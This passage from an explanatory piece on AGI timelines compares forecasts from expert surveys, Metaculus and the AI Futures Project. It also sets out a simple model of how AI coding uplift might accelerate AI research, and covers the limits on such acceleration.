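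| AI Impacts (survey of researchers, 2023) | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts (same survey) | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | A system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 for the weaker set, October 2032 for the stronger |

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. A reader who expects such a slowdown would forecast later dates.

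These dates also change considerably. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. FutureSearch notes that he and his colleague Eli Lifland made their AGI forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. Someone who had planned around any one of these dates would have had to change the plan twice.

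In August the group estimated that progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed, and in early 2028 at 60%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is forecasting something much harder than automated coding, since a model could replace programmers and still do legal work poorly. Its median of 2050 also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only after 2050. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two questions.

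The panel also expects slower progress than METR's trend implies. Its median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters expected this by 2028. When the survey began, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, so eight hours was about two and a half doublings away, or ten to 17 months at the two rates used above. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Most of the experts evidently doubted that the trend would last, and they may also have wondered whether METR would have enough long tasks to measure it.

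On average, these experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be at least as great as electricity's. So they expect very large effects from systems that fall short of their definition of AGI, or before most of them would agree that AGI exists.

AI Impacts, a research project, surveys researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences. It asks about two targets that sound nearly identical, yet the median date for full automation of labour is 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Some of this gap is reasonable, because businesses take time to adopt machines that already work. But Yudkowsky notes that the 2016 survey asked only when machines *could* do all jobs better and more cheaply, and the answers were still 121 years for "all occupations" and 44 years for "every task". A reader of his essay suggested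 that the respondents asked about occupations gave late dates because they had just dated a series of increasingly hard occupations and wanted to stay consistent. Whether or not that explanation is right, many respondents can't have had a settled estimate.

The 2023 survey is also old. Researchers answered it before reasoning models and useful coding agents existed. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's.

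Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post predictions, give earlier dates partly because a system can pass the tests they use without being able to do most jobs. The more demanding set of tests does include some robotics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts for such questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five.

Toby Ord's and Yann LeCun's reasons are more useful than any date they give. Ord doubts that the rate of progress can last. In 2025 he argued that AI companies had gained a lot by multiplying the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which they could afford only while the starting amount was small. His argument supports the claim that present methods won't supply the missing capacities soon, but it is based on cost rather than a barrier in principle, so a cheaper training method would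 weaken it.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack an adequate understanding of the physical world and can't acquire it from text. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, a system that learns to predict the world and uses those predictions to plan. He therefore accepts all three premises if "present methods" means language models. But if the alternative he is working on succeeded quickly, AGI might be close even if he is right about language models.

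Someone who expects automated coding in 2028 may therefore disagree with LeCun about methods, with Ord about costs, and with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly about what is being forecast. Much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

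### AI that speeds up AI research

Narrow and unreliable systems could still bring general intelligence closer if they help researchers build better ones. The capacities that today's systems lack might then arrive sooner than expected from the present rate of progress.

The AI Futures Project measures this help as coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no effect. The group's simple model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, so the time until uplift grows from *U*₀ to *U*₁ is

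*t* = *d* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that the present uplift is 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the uplift will be 20 when AI can replace all the programmers. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. These would take 21 months from August 2026, ending in May 2028. If the present uplift were 1.2, the upper end of what METR's second trial measured, it would take 33 months. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of ten months, it would take 42 months.

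The short doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, which would mean a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so they aren't strictly comparable. Such self-reports were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Kokotajlo allows for some of this by using a longer doubling time. Much of the growth would still be real if employees always exaggerated by the same factor.

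The AI Futures Project made two other calculations, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, and was encouraged when all three gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

Faster coding isn't the same as faster research. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results. If coding takes a share *f* of their working time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

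1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. With *f* = ½ and *s* = 4, research work speeds up by a factor of only 1.6, and even instant coding couldn't raise this above 2. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, privately estimated a factor of 1.7 for all the human work in AI research. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. That is compatible with its employees' estimate of 4 for coding as long as coding was less than about two-thirds of the work.

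Even the factor of 1.6 applies to people's work, not to overall progress. If a laboratory's staff have ideas twice as fast but it has the same number of chips, it can't run twice as many large experiments. In August, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to include the training runs developers need before a new idea improves an AI system, which lowered the estimated probability of very rapid acceleration. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that steps that can't happen in parallel would make AI take at least six months to go from replacing programmers to matching top experts in almost every mental task.

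Results on tests of research skill are open to similar doubts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven problems in RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts. Epoch AI cautions that these problems are clean and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

Choosing good experiments might be the part of research that people keep doing longest. In early results from P-Zero Research, which tests models' judgement about research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on problems whose answers the testers can verify. Researchers trying to give a model lasting memory would have to choose between experiments whose value might not be clear for months.
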